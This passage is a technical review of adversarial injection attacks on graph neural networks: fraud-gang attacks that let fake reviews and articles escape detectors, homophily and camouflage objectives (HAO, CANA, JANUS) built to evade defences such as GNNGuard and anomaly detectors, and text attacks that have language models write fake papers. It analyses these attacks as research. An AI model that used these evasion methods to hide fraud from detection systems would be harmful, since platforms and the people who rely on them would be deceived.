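Choi and colleagues tested it on fake news articles, fake Yelp reviews and fraudulent insurance claims. The features were continuous for articles and reviews, and binary for claims. The victims were three detectors designed for fraudsters who hide among honest users. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select similar neighbours, and GAGA combines neighbours in groups. With a GCN as the surrogate, the percentages of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that escaped detection were:

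| Data and detector | No attack | TDGIA | G-NIA | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 55.2 | 60.7 | 88.4 |
| News, PC-GNN | 55.6 | 60.7 | 66.3 | 89.4 |
| News, GAGA | 21.7 | 24.6 | 25.8 | 41.3 |
| Reviews, CARE-GNN | 29.8 | 30.1 | 34.8 | 55.6 |
| Reviews, PC-GNN | 59.1 | 58.3 | 63.6 | 94.2 |
| Reviews, GAGA | 28.0 | 28.2 | 28.8 | 29.6 |
| Insurance, CARE-GNN | 16.4 | 18.3 | 15.9 | 18.6 |
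| Insurance, PC-GNN | 16.2 | 18.3 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| Insurance, GAGA | 15.7 | 23.4 | 17.1 | 27.3 |

MonTi's lead was large on news and on two of the three review tests, and small elsewhere, except against PC-GNN on insurance, where G2A2C slightly beat it with 20.1%. G2A2C ran out of memory on the other two graphs because it stores the whole sequence of injections.

The attack budgets were large. On the news graph, the attacker added an average of 52 nodes and 2,356 edges per gang, while a gang in the test set had about 12 fake articles. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN were also weak detectors to begin with, missing about half of these articles without any attack.

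MonTi helped the largest gangs most. Against CARE-GNN, it raised the share of undetected articles from 55.0% to 98.7% for gangs with more than 1,000 articles and direct neighbours combined, and from 48.0% to 58.7% for gangs with at most 10. Choi and colleagues warn that large gangs are a particular threat, but the node budget grew with neighbourhood size, up to a cap, so larger budgets explain part of the difference.

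Dividing the edges freely among the injected nodes accounts for little of MonTi's success. When Choi and colleagues gave every injected node the same number of edges on the news graph, the rates fell by only 1.2 to 1.5 points. Choosing edges at random lowered them by 4 to 9 points, and copying features from random real nodes lowered them by 11 to 18. The argument against fixed degrees is sound, but with thousands of edges available, an even split wastes too few of them to matter much.

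### When training a generator saves time

The full version of the paper, *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024), includes running times, in seconds, for attacks on GAGA:

| Method and stage | News | Reviews | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-NIA, training | 14,757 | 7,574 | 1,348 |
| G-NIA, attacks | 123 | 57 | 11 |
| MonTi, training | 1,581 | 1,365 | 140 |
| MonTi, attacks | 119 | 53 | 14 |
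| TDGIA, attacks | 9,874 | 1,397 | 3,171 |
| *Cluster Attack*, attacks | 3,686 | 1,158 | Over five days |

Once trained, both generators were far faster than the methods that optimise each attack. But on the news data, training G-NIA took longer than all of TDGIA's attacks combined, while MonTi would have saved enough time to make up for its training after about a sixth of the attacks. On the review data, even MonTi took slightly longer than TDGIA when training is included. An attacker with a single gang to protect would have saved time by optimising that one attack.

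The full version also tests MonTi with one node and one edge per target. It reached 96.4% on OGB-Products, ahead of G-NIA's 94.9%, and 85.3% on Pubmed, ahead of G2A2C's 82.0%. These leads are small compared with how much reproductions of older attacks vary. TDGIA, for example, reached 47.2% on Pubmed in this test and 67.2% in the G2A2C paper.

### Target-aware reinforcement learning in 2026

In July 2026, Lan and Yuan introduced TIRBA, another actor-critic attack. It is meant to coordinate features and edges better than attacks such as G2A2C, which cannot take account of where a node will connect when generating its features. With a tight budget, the attacker has no spare nodes or edges to make up for a poor match between features and edges.

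TIRBA has one network branch for features and another for edges. Halfway through, the branches exchange their results, and both receive a description of the target. The critic now uses the difference between the target's state and the average state of its real neighbours, which measures how far an injected node has pulled the target away from them. TIRBA still generates features before edges, as G-NIA and G2A2C do, and uses the features to score the edges. Unlike in those methods, the feature branch already has information from the edge branch.

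Lan and Yuan compared TIRBA with four other attacks, including G2A2C and TDGIA, using one node and one edge per target. It had the highest misclassification rate in all 16 combinations of graph and victim model. Its lead over the strongest rival in each, in percentage points, was:

| Victim | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 15.8 | 15.4 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| SGC | 20.8 | 14.5 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
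| APPNP | 26.3 | 13.8 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Graph attention network | 6.3 | 8.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |

The average lead is 10.2 points, and the lead over G2A2C alone is 17.7 points. The test cannot show that better coordination between features and edges caused the lead, because it allowed only one edge per injected node. TIRBA always uses the first edge to link the injected node to the target, which left no edges for its edge network to choose.

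The gain must therefore come from TIRBA's features and how it learns them. Besides the guidance towards the second most likely class, one possible reason is that TIRBA's features can take fractional values, while G2A2C rounds its features to 0 or 1 on binary data. Another attack that simply optimised features by projected gradient descent also beat G2A2C on Cora, by 6 to 18 points across all four victim models, which suggests that G2A2C's features could have been better.

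Lan and Yuan raised the edge budget in a separate test on Cora and Pubmed, where TIRBA's success rate rose and then levelled off. Comparing TIRBA with G2A2C at several edges per node would test their argument more directly. So would comparing it with MonTi, which already generates features and edges together but was not among the attacks they compared. Like the G2A2C paper, Lan and Yuan do not report a query count for their tests.

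## HAO: keeping injected nodes similar to their neighbours

TDGIA keeps injected features within a range of values but otherwise optimises them only for damage, so an injected node may look nothing like the nodes it links to. A defence can exploit this by cutting links between dissimilar nodes. In 2022, Chen and colleagues analysed this weakness and proposed the *harmonious adversarial objective* (HAO), which extends the attack loss with a term that rewards similarity between an injected node and its neighbours. An attacker can add HAO to any method that optimises features using gradients, including TDGIA and G-NIA.

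### An injected node can stand in for an added edge

Chen and colleagues first considered an undefended model. By their Theorem 1, an injection attack can do at least as much harm as a modification attack, with a budget that is no larger, when the target is a linearised network, $Z = \hat{A}^k X \Theta$, with $k$ layers, fixed weights $\Theta$ and no ReLU. The theorem assumes that every node has at least one link, that the budgets are small compared with the graph, and that both attacks are optimal.

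The proof turns modifications into injections. Suppose that a modification attacker adds an edge between the target $u$ and a node $v$ of another class. The injection attacker instead adds a new node $w$ with links to both. Let $d_u$ and $d_v$ be the degrees of $u$ and $v$ before the attack, counting each node's link to itself. In a single layer, the added edge would bring $v$'s features to $u$ with a weight of $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$. The injected node has degree 3, so its features reach $u$ with a weight of $1/\sqrt{3(d_u+1)}$. The two contributions are equal if

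$$X_w = \sqrt{\frac{3}{d_v + 1}}\; X_v$$

For example, if $v$ has degree 11, $w$'s features must be half as large as $v$'s. Because $v$ has at least one real link, $d_v$ is at least 2 and the factor never exceeds 1, so $X_w$ stays inside any feature range that includes zero. With more layers the formula changes, because $v$'s own features also reach $u$ through $w$. Once the injected node has the same effect as the edge, the attacker can keep optimising the node's features to do more damage.

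The result depends on how one counts the budget. In the theorem, one injected node counts the same as one added edge, although the node adds two edges and a feature vector. An added edge also changes the prediction for $v$, and a single feature vector cannot usually reproduce the effects on both $u$ and $v$. The proof matches only the effect on $u$, so it supports the theorem better for attacks on chosen targets than for attacks on a whole test set. For deleted edges and altered features, Chen and colleagues use an injected node that links only to $u$, but give less detail for that argument.

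### Optimised features drift away from the target

The further optimisation that makes injection stronger also makes it easier to spot. The usual measure here is *cosine similarity*, which depends only on the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

To analyse the drift, Chen and colleagues assume idealised features that reveal each node's class. Each class has one feature, which is 1 for nodes of that class and $-1/(C-1)$ for all other nodes, where $C$ is the number of classes. With three classes, $u$ could have the features (1, −0.5, −0.5) and $v$ the features (−0.5, 1, −0.5), which gives them a cosine similarity of −0.5. An injected node that starts as a scaled copy of $v$ has the same similarity to $u$. If each feature raises the score of its own class, the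 attacker gains by lowering the first feature and raising the other two. The injected node ends up at (−0.5, 1, 1), the limit of the range, and its similarity to $u$ falls to −0.82.

Theorem 2 adds a defence that cuts every edge whose two nodes have a similarity no higher than the lowest found across the original edges. Against this defence, an injection attack that starts from a modification attack and then optimises the injected nodes' features does no more harm than the modification attack.

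The assumptions weaken this result. With these features, any two nodes of different classes have the same similarity, $-1/(C-1)$, so the defence also cuts the edges that a modification attacker adds between classes, and the two attacks perform equally well. The proof works through the case of two classes, where the injected node starts exactly opposite to the target and cannot become less similar. It also dismisses as unlikely the case where an injected edge stays above the threshold. On real data, where similarity takes many values, the drift can make the two attacks perform differently, but the evidence for this is experimental.

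Chen and colleagues also work out how much a single injected node must differ from its target to change the target's predicted class. The injected node has to differ more, and is therefore more conspicuous, when the target is harder to attack because it has many links, neighbours like itself, or features that identify its class even without the graph.

### GNNGuard: trusting similar neighbours

*GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) had already described a defence of this kind, an addition to graph neural networks that gives similar neighbours more weight and cuts links between dissimilar ones. Zhang and Zitnik designed it to counter poisoning attacks that change edges, not to counter injection at test time.

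In each layer, GNNGuard first computes the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ between node $u$'s current vector and that of each neighbour $v$. It then turns the similarities into weights:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_j s_{uj}} \cdot \frac{n_u}{n_u + 1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{n_u + 1}$$

where the sum runs over $u$'s neighbours and $n_u$ is the number of them with non-zero similarity. Suppose a node has two real neighbours with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, and an injected one with a similarity of 0.1. The weights are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05, and the node's own features get 0.25. A plain mean would give the injected node 0.25.

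Next, a small learned layer computes a score for each edge from its weights in both directions, which differ because each node scales its own weights. GNNGuard cuts the edge if the score is below a threshold. Finally, it mixes each layer's weights with those of the previous layer so that the pruned graph does not change abruptly between layers.

Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard on 40 targets per graph that the model had classified correctly. After Nettack altered the targets' links, a GCN trained on the altered Cora classified 25.0% of the targets correctly without GNNGuard and 70.5% with it. On ogbn-arxiv, the figures were 23.5% and 42.5%. Pruning contributed more than layer mixing. Accuracy on ogbn-arxiv fell to 35.0% without pruning and to 40.5% without mixing.

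In one example, a paper on peer-to-peer networks had four citations. Nettack added four links between it and very different papers on artificial intelligence, and the retrained model assigned it to that field. With GNNGuard, the model again classified it correctly.

GNNGuard's released code compares every pair of nodes, which is impractical on a large graph, so Chen and colleagues wrote a faster version that compares only linked nodes. They also built RGAT, an attention network that ignores neighbours below a similarity threshold. They call all such models *homophily defenders*. Averaged over their attacks on Cora, accuracy was 36.6% for a plain GCN, 65.0% for GNNGuard and 66.6% for RGAT.

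An attacker who knows which single property a filter checks can choose edges that pass. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, demonstrated this kind of weakness for modification attacks. They designed attacks specifically for seven popular defences, including GNNGuard, and most of the defences were little or no better than an undefended model. HAO applies the same idea to injection attacks.

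### The objective

Chen and colleagues define the *node-centric homophily* of a node $u$ as its similarity to a weighted sum of its neighbours:

$$h_u = \cos(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}$$

A simpler alternative, *edge-centric homophily*, is the similarity between the two nodes joined by an edge. HAO uses node-centric homophily instead because it weights neighbours by degree, as a GCN does, and extends more easily to neighbours further away. Both measures compare features, since the attacker doesn't know all the labels.

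HAO then subtracts the mean homophily of the $N_I$ injected nodes from the attack loss:

$$\min_{V,\,A_I,\,X_I}\; L_{\text{atk}} - \frac{\lambda}{N_I} \sum_{v} h_v$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to similarity. A strict limit would be harder to use, because an attacker who first optimised freely and then removed every edge that broke the limit might be left with no injected edges.

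A small example shows the effect of $\lambda$. A target and its one real neighbour both have the features (0.8, 0.6). The model takes the plain mean of the target and its neighbours, and predicts the correct class if the first feature of the mean is larger than the second. The attack loss is the difference between the two, so a negative loss means that the class flips. One injected node links to the target, and the attacker compares three feature vectors for it:

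| Injected features | Attack loss | Similarity | HAO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | HAO, $\lambda = 1$ | HAO, $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | −0.53 | −0.14 | **−0.52** | −0.39 | 0.17 |
| (0.2, 1) | −0.13 | 0.75 | −0.21 | **−0.88** | −3.86 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.80 | **−4.80** |

The bold entry in each column is the lowest. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the attacker chooses the most damaging features, but a defence that cuts edges with a similarity below 0.1 disconnects the injected node from the target. With $\lambda = 1$, the attacker chooses features that pass this defence and still flip the target's predicted class. With $\lambda = 5$, the best choice is an exact copy of the target's features, which does no damage.

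Under the same assumptions as Theorem 2, Theorem 3 states that an attack with HAO disturbs the graph's homophily no more than the same attack without it, and does at least as much damage against the pruning defence. The theorem covers any positive $\lambda$, including values so large that the attack has no effect, so $\lambda$ has to be chosen by experiment.

HAO rewards an injected node for being similar to its neighbours' combined features, whereas GNNGuard checks similarity across each edge. Suppose an injected node has the features (1, 0) and links to three targets of equal degree, two with the features (1, 0) and one with (−1, 0). Its node-centric homophily is 1, the maximum, but a defence that examines single edges would still cut the third link.

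### MetaGIA, AGIA and ATDGIA: choosing edges to suit the objective

Attacks such as TDGIA choose edges on the assumption that the features will later do as much harm as possible. With HAO they will not, because the similarity term holds them back. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed three ways to choose edges that take account of the features:

- MetaGIA uses *meta-gradients*. The gradient for an edge includes the edge's indirect effect through the features that the attacker would choose after adding it.
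- AGIA gives every possible edge a weight between 0 and 1 and alternates between optimising features and weights. It then keeps the highest-weighted edges of each injected node, up to the degree budget.
- ATDGIA ranks targets by a formula, as TDGIA does.

ATDGIA's score for a target $u$ is

$$s_u = (1 - p_u)\left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{b\,d_u}} + \frac{0.1}{d_u}\right)$$

if the surrogate still predicts the target's presumed label, and zero otherwise. Here $p_u$ is the probability of that label and $b$ is the degree budget. The second factor is TDGIA's, but the first reverses TDGIA's preference for confident predictions. Take two targets of the same degree with $p_u$ at 0.9 and 0.5. TDGIA scores the first about 16% higher, while ATDGIA scores the second five times as high. Targets that have already flipped receive no more edges.

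Chen and colleagues found that the similarity term made AGIA worse at choosing edges, possibly because edges are discrete, so they used the term only for the features. On large graphs, they ran MetaGIA and AGIA on a batch of the most vulnerable targets at a time.

### Results against 38 models

The tests covered six graphs and 38 models, from plain GCNs to combinations of defences. Besides the homophily defenders, these included RobustGCN and models with layer normalisation or FLAG, a form of adversarial training that perturbs features. The attacker used a three-layer GCN as a surrogate and could not see the victim model. Chen and colleagues report the highest accuracy in each group of defences, so an attack looks strong only if it lowers the accuracy of every model in the group.

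The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the best homophily defender without added normalisation or adversarial training. Computers is a network of products that people buy together. "PGD" means random edges with features optimised by projected gradient descent.

| Attack | Cora | Cora, with HAO | Citeseer | Citeseer, with HAO | Computers | Computers, with HAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
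| None | 85.7 | | 74.9 | | 93.2 | |
| PGD | 83.1 | 52.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 84.9 | 79.3 |
| MetaGIA | 83.6 | 49.3 | 74.7 | 68.0 | 84.9 | 79.0 |
| AGIA | 83.4 | 47.2 | 74.7 | 70.2 | 85.2 | 75.1 |
| TDGIA | 83.4 | 57.0 | 74.8 | 60.9 | 88.3 | 74.8 |
| ATDGIA | 83.1 | 42.2 | 74.7 | 61.1 | 86.0 | 80.9 |

Without HAO, the attacks barely reduced accuracy on Cora and Citeseer. Adding HAO lowered accuracy by a further 26 to 41 points on Cora and by 4 to 14 points on Citeseer and Computers. On Cora and Computers, every attack with HAO reduced the best homophily defender's accuracy below that of a network that ignores the links, which scored 61.8% on Cora and 84.1% on Computers.

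The attack budgets were large. On Cora, the attacker added 60 nodes with up to 20 edges each, increasing the number of edges in the graph by up to about 23%.

Combining defences helped a great deal. The best combination on Cora still had an accuracy of 75% to 79% under attacks with HAO, compared with about 86% under the same attacks without it. In a separate test on Reddit with 800 targets, PGD with HAO lowered the best homophily defender from 94.1% to 56.4%, but the best combination only from 97.1% to 84.9%. (For ogbn-arxiv, Reddit and the KDD Cup graph, the summary and the detailed results assign the same figures to different attacks, so comparisons between AGIA, TDGIA and ATDGIA are unreliable there.)

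The defences were probably not tuned against HAO either. Chen and colleagues picked similarity thresholds of 0.1 to 0.2 that worked well on clean data and under PGD. A defender who expected HAO could raise the threshold, but this would also remove more real edges. The average node-centric homophily on Computers and Reddit is only 0.31.

### What HAO costs

Keeping injected nodes similar to their neighbours makes an attack less damaging to a model that doesn't check for similarity. Chen and colleagues found that attacks on an undefended GCN became weaker as $\lambda$ grew. They call the loss slight, but they had searched for values of $\lambda$ that did not weaken the attack on the surrogate, which was also an undefended GCN.

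HAO weakened the attack much more against some other models. On Computers, PGD reduced the accuracy of a graph attention network with layer normalisation to 52.2% without HAO, but only to 69.2% with it. Against GNNGuard on the same graph, HAO made the attack stronger, reducing accuracy from 84.9% to 54.3%. Averaged over all the models on Cora, HAO lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 6.3 points, depending on the attack. HAO therefore helps an attacker a lot if the victim prunes dissimilar links, but may make the attack much weaker if it doesn't.

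HAO also needs graphs in which neighbours are normally similar. Chen and colleagues tested it on Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks in which linked nodes usually have different labels, and found that it still helped against homophily defenders. But on Chameleon it made PGD weaker on average, with accuracy under attack rising from 33.2% to 38.0%. Both graphs are an easy test for HAO because neighbours have similar features despite their different labels. Their average node-centric homophily is about 0.6, twice that of Reddit.

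Later work still uses homophily as a measure. *Navigating the Black Box* chooses injected texts by how much they differ from the target's surroundings, giving more weight to nodes that matter more to the prediction. *Devil's Hand* (2025), which poisons a form of graph learning designed to protect users' private data, uses both kinds of homophily to test whether its attack can be detected. The attack hardly changed either distribution, which suggests that a small enough attack can pass the test without an objective for preserving homophily.

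### CANA: fooling a network that looks at the surroundings

An injected node can look normal in ways other than being similar to its neighbours. Tao and colleagues call HAO a one-sided heuristic that needs a graph in which neighbours are very similar, and in their tests it hid few of G-NIA's nodes from anomaly detectors. Their framework, CANA, compares the *ego networks* of injected and real nodes. A node's ego network consists of the node, all nodes within two links of it, and the edges between them.

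CANA trains a discriminator to tell the ego networks of injected nodes from those of real ones, while the attacker minimises

$$L = L_{\text{atk}} + \alpha L_{\text{cam}} + \beta L_{\text{div}}$$

The camouflage loss $L_{\text{cam}}$ is high when the discriminator recognises the injected nodes. The diversity loss $L_{\text{div}}$ decreases as the injected nodes differ more from one another, which prevents the attacker from producing many copies of one node that deceives the discriminator. Greedy-GAN also trained an attacker against a discriminator in 2018, but its discriminator used only a node's own features.

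The method aims to make injected nodes match real ones, including in how similar they usually are to their neighbours, so it does not need a graph with high homophily. The table gives misclassification rates on Reddit in per cent. The first column averages the rates measured after filtering the graph with each of five anomaly detectors.

| Attack | Five detectors | GNNGuard | FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|
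| None | 9.2 | 17.6 | 8.1 |
| PGD | 12.2 | 24.8 | 18.0 |
| PGD with HAO | 12.9 | 52.2 | 15.5 |
| PGD with CANA | 43.7 | 34.8 | 23.4 |
| TDGIA | 17.4 | 26.3 | 20.1 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 8.7 | 50.5 | 15.8 |
| TDGIA with CANA | 30.4 | 25.8 | 16.9 |
| G-NIA | 8.2 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
| G-NIA with HAO | 8.3 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| G-NIA with CANA | 48.2 | 24.0 | 36.4 |

CANA was far better at getting past the detectors, which it was designed to evade. HAO did better against GNNGuard when combined with PGD or TDGIA, as one would expect, since it optimises almost exactly what GNNGuard measures.

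HAO sometimes made injected nodes more conspicuous. On a network of Amazon products, the average distance from an injected node's features to those of the nearest real node was 3.5 for TDGIA alone, 10.9 for TDGIA with HAO, and 1.5 for TDGIA with CANA. For real nodes it was 0.7. HAO probably increased the distance partly because cosine similarity ignores length. In the earlier example, the features (2, 10) are as similar to the target as (0.2, 1), but they contribute ten times as much to the mean and would stand out to any detector that measures length.

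On the product network, CANA took 3 to 8 times as long to train as the attack it modified, while HAO added little or no training time. Too much weight on camouflage also weakened the attack, and when there was no defence, plain G-NIA did more damage than G-NIA with CANA. Tao and colleagues suggest that an attacker first inject 1% of the budget without camouflage, and use CANA for the rest only if that fails. This assumes that the attacker can observe the victim's predictions and that the failed attempt does not alert the defender.

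### JANUS: matching local features and larger patterns

*JANUS* (September 2025) argues that HAO imitates a stand-in for normality instead of the real data, and that CANA considers each injected node's surroundings separately, so many plausible injections could still form an odd pattern together. Its method therefore has one term for local features and another for structure. It trains the attack by reinforcement learning, much as G2A2C does.

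The local term uses *optimal transport*, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another. For each target, the attacker samples real feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from well-connected nodes nearby. The loss for an injected vector $x$ is

$$L_{\text{OT}} = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \gamma_j\, \|x - x_j\|^2, \qquad \gamma_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \gamma_j = 1$$

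With only these constraints, the minimum puts all the weight on the closest sample, so the loss is the squared distance to that sample. Standard optimal transport would also require every $\gamma_j$ to equal $1/n$. The loss would then be the average squared distance, which is smallest at the mean of the samples. The difference matters for binary features because the mean usually contains fractions, which no real node has.

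Unlike cosine similarity, this distance does depend on length, so very long vectors no longer escape the penalty.

For structure, a discriminator compares altered graphs with real ones. The generator also receives a random code, which a second network must recover from the altered subgraph. This forces the generator to produce different recognisable patterns instead of repeating one. The code by itself does not make those patterns realistic, because only the discriminator compares them with the real graph.

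The paper's test under defences used 1,000 injected nodes with two edges each on Citeseer, and 2,099 nodes with seven edges each on the product network. The misclassification rates in per cent were:

| Attack | Citeseer, FLAG | Citeseer, GNNGuard | Products, FLAG | Products, GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 43.7 | 45.8 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| TDGIA with CANA | 44.0 | 48.9 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 47.9 | 49.6 | 87.3 | 90.9 |
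| *JANUS* | 50.5 | 60.4 | 98.1 | 93.2 |

*JANUS* led in every column, though by only 2 to 3 points in two of them. The figures for the older attacks are hard to reconcile with those of Tao and colleagues, who also injected 2,099 nodes into a product network of the same size. In their test, TDGIA with HAO reached 33.7% against GNNGuard, compared with 90.9% here. They allowed three edges per node instead of seven, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all.

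The paper tested detection only on the product network and only with isolation forest, an outlier detector that was also among the five in the CANA tests. The detector's AUC was 0.90 for TDGIA with HAO and 0.48 for *JANUS*, about the same as guessing.

Surprisingly, removing the terms meant to hide the attack made it less effective. On an undefended GCN trained on Citeseer, the full method misled the model on 66.9% of targets. The rate fell to 58.3% without the local term, 52.6% without the structural term, and 43.2% without either. The paper concludes that stealth makes an attack more effective, whereas HAO and CANA both gave up some damage to gain stealth. Another possible explanation is that the extra terms make training by reinforcement learning easier. The version without either term did worse than G2A2C, a similar method that reached 50.3% on the same graph, so it may not have been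 well tuned.

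## Text-level attacks: turning injected embeddings back into words

HAO, CANA and *JANUS* are all designed to make an injected node's vector look normal, but none of them checks whether any text could produce that vector. On a citation or social network, an attacker submits words, and the defender turns them into a vector with an encoder that the attacker usually doesn't know. Lei and colleagues raised this objection at NeurIPS 2024 and measured how much damage injection does when the attacker has to supply text.

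If the attacker guesses the defender's encoder wrong, the injected embeddings can also reveal the attack. For example, a vector without zeros is easy to spot if the defender uses a bag of words.

### Three ways to inject text

Lei and colleagues built three attacks:

- *Inversion* optimises an embedding and then reconstructs a text from it.
- *Prompting* asks a language model for text that should confuse the classifier, and then optimises only the edges.
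- *WTGIA*, the word-frequency-based text-level graph injection attack, optimises a list of words and has a language model write a text that contains them.

The victim was an already trained three-layer GCN. On Cora, the attacker could add 60 nodes with up to 20 edges each. One encoder was a bag of words with a dictionary of 500 common words. The other was GTR, a pretrained language model that turns a text into a dense unit vector.

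The table gives the GCN's accuracy in per cent. The text attacks all use MetaGIA to place edges, while the embedding row gives the best result from five edge-placement methods.

| Injected content | Encoder | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GTR | 87.19 | 75.93 | 87.91 |
| Optimised embeddings, no text | GTR | 31.14 | 21.45 | 38.32 |
| Inverted text | GTR | 71.35 | 69.39 | 58.96 |
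| Inverted text, with HAO | GTR | 65.77 | 65.11 | 58.56 |
| Prompted text, best prompt | GTR | 80.78 | 73.28 | 77.50 |
| None | Bag of words | 86.48 | 75.92 | 86.42 |
| WTGIA text | Bag of words | 51.58 | 51.25 | 48.62 |

On Cora, the best attack on embeddings lowered the model's accuracy by 56 points. When the attacker had to turn the embeddings into text, the drop was 16 points, or 21 with HAO. Prompting lowered accuracy by only about six points. WTGIA did far more damage than either text-based method, although against a different encoder. With another way of placing edges, it lowered accuracy to 35.33%.

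### Why inversion produces gibberish

The inversion attack relies on Vec2Text, a 2023 method that guesses a text from its embedding, encodes the guess, and corrects it based on the difference between the two embeddings. Lei and colleagues allowed 20 corrections. They report that Vec2Text can recover 66% of texts with an average length of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), but that figure is for the embeddings of real text.

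An optimised embedding usually doesn't correspond to any text. Projecting it onto the unit sphere gives it the right length, but the embeddings of readable texts fill only a small part of that sphere. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, converting the embeddings to text lost most of the attack. When they encoded the reconstructed texts again, the average cosine similarity to the optimised embeddings was only 0.14 on Cora and 0.06 on Pubmed.

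HAO helps because it moves the injected embeddings closer to those of real papers. On Cora it raised the similarity to 0.67. But giving HAO more weight also constrains the attacker more, which weakens the attack. Under the MetaGIA variant, accuracy was 67.83% with three times the default HAO weight and 77.28% with five times.

The texts made little sense even with HAO. Without it, some of the fake machine-learning papers were fragments about album liner notes. Lei and colleagues measured readability by *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds the next word hard to predict. They used GPT-2 and the first 32 tokens of each text. On Cora the averages were:

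| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Real papers | 110 |
| Inverted | 624 |
| Inverted, with HAO | 547 |
| Prompted | 14 to 21 |
| WTGIA, written by GPT-3.5 | 54 |
| WTGIA, written by Llama 3 | 90 |

Lei and colleagues treat lower perplexity as better, but the prompted texts are far more predictable than real abstracts, and a defender could look for that too. The WTGIA texts from Llama 3 have the perplexity closest to that of real abstracts.

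Prompting, by contrast, fails because the language model receives no signal about which words would change the classifier's predictions. Lei and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write papers that differed from their future neighbours, papers on unrelated subjects such as sport or history, and papers that mixed all of the dataset's topics. The texts were fluent, but the classifier's accuracy on Cora stayed between 80.8% and 86.2% across all the prompts and ways of placing edges.

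### WTGIA: choose the words first

WTGIA goes back to binary features because a list of words is much easier to turn into text than a dense vector. If a text contains every word on the list and no other word from the dictionary, its bag-of-words vector is exactly the one the attacker optimised.

The attack follows these steps:

1. Link the injected nodes to targets, and start each node with an empty word list.
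2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss for every possible word on every injected node.
3. Switch the entry that helps the attack most, skipping nodes that have reached their word limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every node has reached the limit.
5. Have a language model write a title and abstract around each list.
6. Check which words are missing and ask for corrections, over three rounds at most. Keep the text that uses the largest share of the list.

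Lei and colleagues adapted steps 2 to 4 from AFGSM, but on Cora they recompute the gradient after every word, which makes the search more like the Greedy attack of 2018. On Pubmed, they switch 50 entries at a time to save computation.

They also drop AFGSM's co-occurrence rule, which excludes almost nothing here. About 97% of word pairs on Cora and 99.97% on Pubmed appear together in at least one real paper, which is unsurprising with a dictionary of only 500 common words.

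Keeping unwanted words out of the text is harder than putting the right ones in, because a list of 30 words to include leaves 470 to avoid. With Llama 3, whose weights are public, the attacker can block the forbidden words while the model writes. As printed, the formula for this multiplies a forbidden word's raw score by zero, which would not reliably block the word, whereas setting the score to a large negative number would. With GPT-3.5, Lei and colleagues only specify the words to include.

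Converting to text weakened the attack only slightly. Averaged over five ways of placing edges on Cora, accuracy fell to 46.5% with the word lists alone, 47.1% with texts written by Llama 3, and 47.7% with texts written by GPT-3.5. Requiring GPT-3.5 to stay within Cora's seven topics weakened the attack by about one more percentage point.

These figures are for lists as long as the average paper's, about 30 dictionary words. Longer lists do more damage as vectors, but the language model stops using all the words:

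| Words on the list | Share used by Llama 3 | Words used |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 93% | 28 |
| 50 | 87% | 43 |
| 100 | 51% | 51 |

Doubling the list from 50 words to 100 adds only eight words to the text. The language model also probably leaves out the words that fit the subject worst, which may be the most harmful ones. On Cora and Citeseer, the text attack was strongest with lists of about 50 words and weaker with longer ones.

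### A bound on harmful words

A defence that cuts links between dissimilar papers limits which words the attacker can use. Lei and colleagues derive how many harmful words an injected node can still contain when its cosine similarity to its target must be at least $c$.

Suppose the target contains $k$ dictionary words. The injected node contains $a$ of these and $b$ words that the target does not contain. Lei and colleagues count the $b$ words as harmful, on the assumption that they point to other classes. The cosine similarity of two binary vectors is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts, so the attacker needs

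$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{k\,(a+b)}} \ge c, \qquad a + b \le m$$

where $m$ is the limit on words per injected node. Let $n = a + b$ be the number of words that the attacker actually uses. The similarity condition becomes $a \ge c\sqrt{kn}$, so

$$b = n - a \le n - c\sqrt{kn}$$

The right-hand side is positive only if $n$ is greater than $c^2 k$, and from there it grows with $n$. The attacker therefore does best by using the whole limit, $n = m$, which gives

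$$b \le m - c\sqrt{mk}$$

rounded down to a whole number. With $m = k = 20$ and $c = 0.5$, the bound is $20 - 0.5 \times 20 = 10$. The injected node shares 10 words with the target and has 10 harmful ones, which puts the similarity at exactly 0.5.

For a target with 20 words, other limits allow the following numbers of harmful words:

| Word limit $m$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
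| 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 | 10 | 18 |
| 40 | 25 | 37 |

A threshold of 0.1, which Lei and colleagues use in their tests, rules out very little.

The proof omits the condition that $a$ is at most $k$, since the injected node cannot share more words with the target than the target has. This condition matters when $m$ is greater than $k/c^2$, which is 80 words in the example with $c = 0.5$. For $m = 100$, the formula gives 77 harmful words, but the true maximum is 60. At a threshold of 0.1, the condition would matter only above 2,000 words, far more than the dictionary contains.

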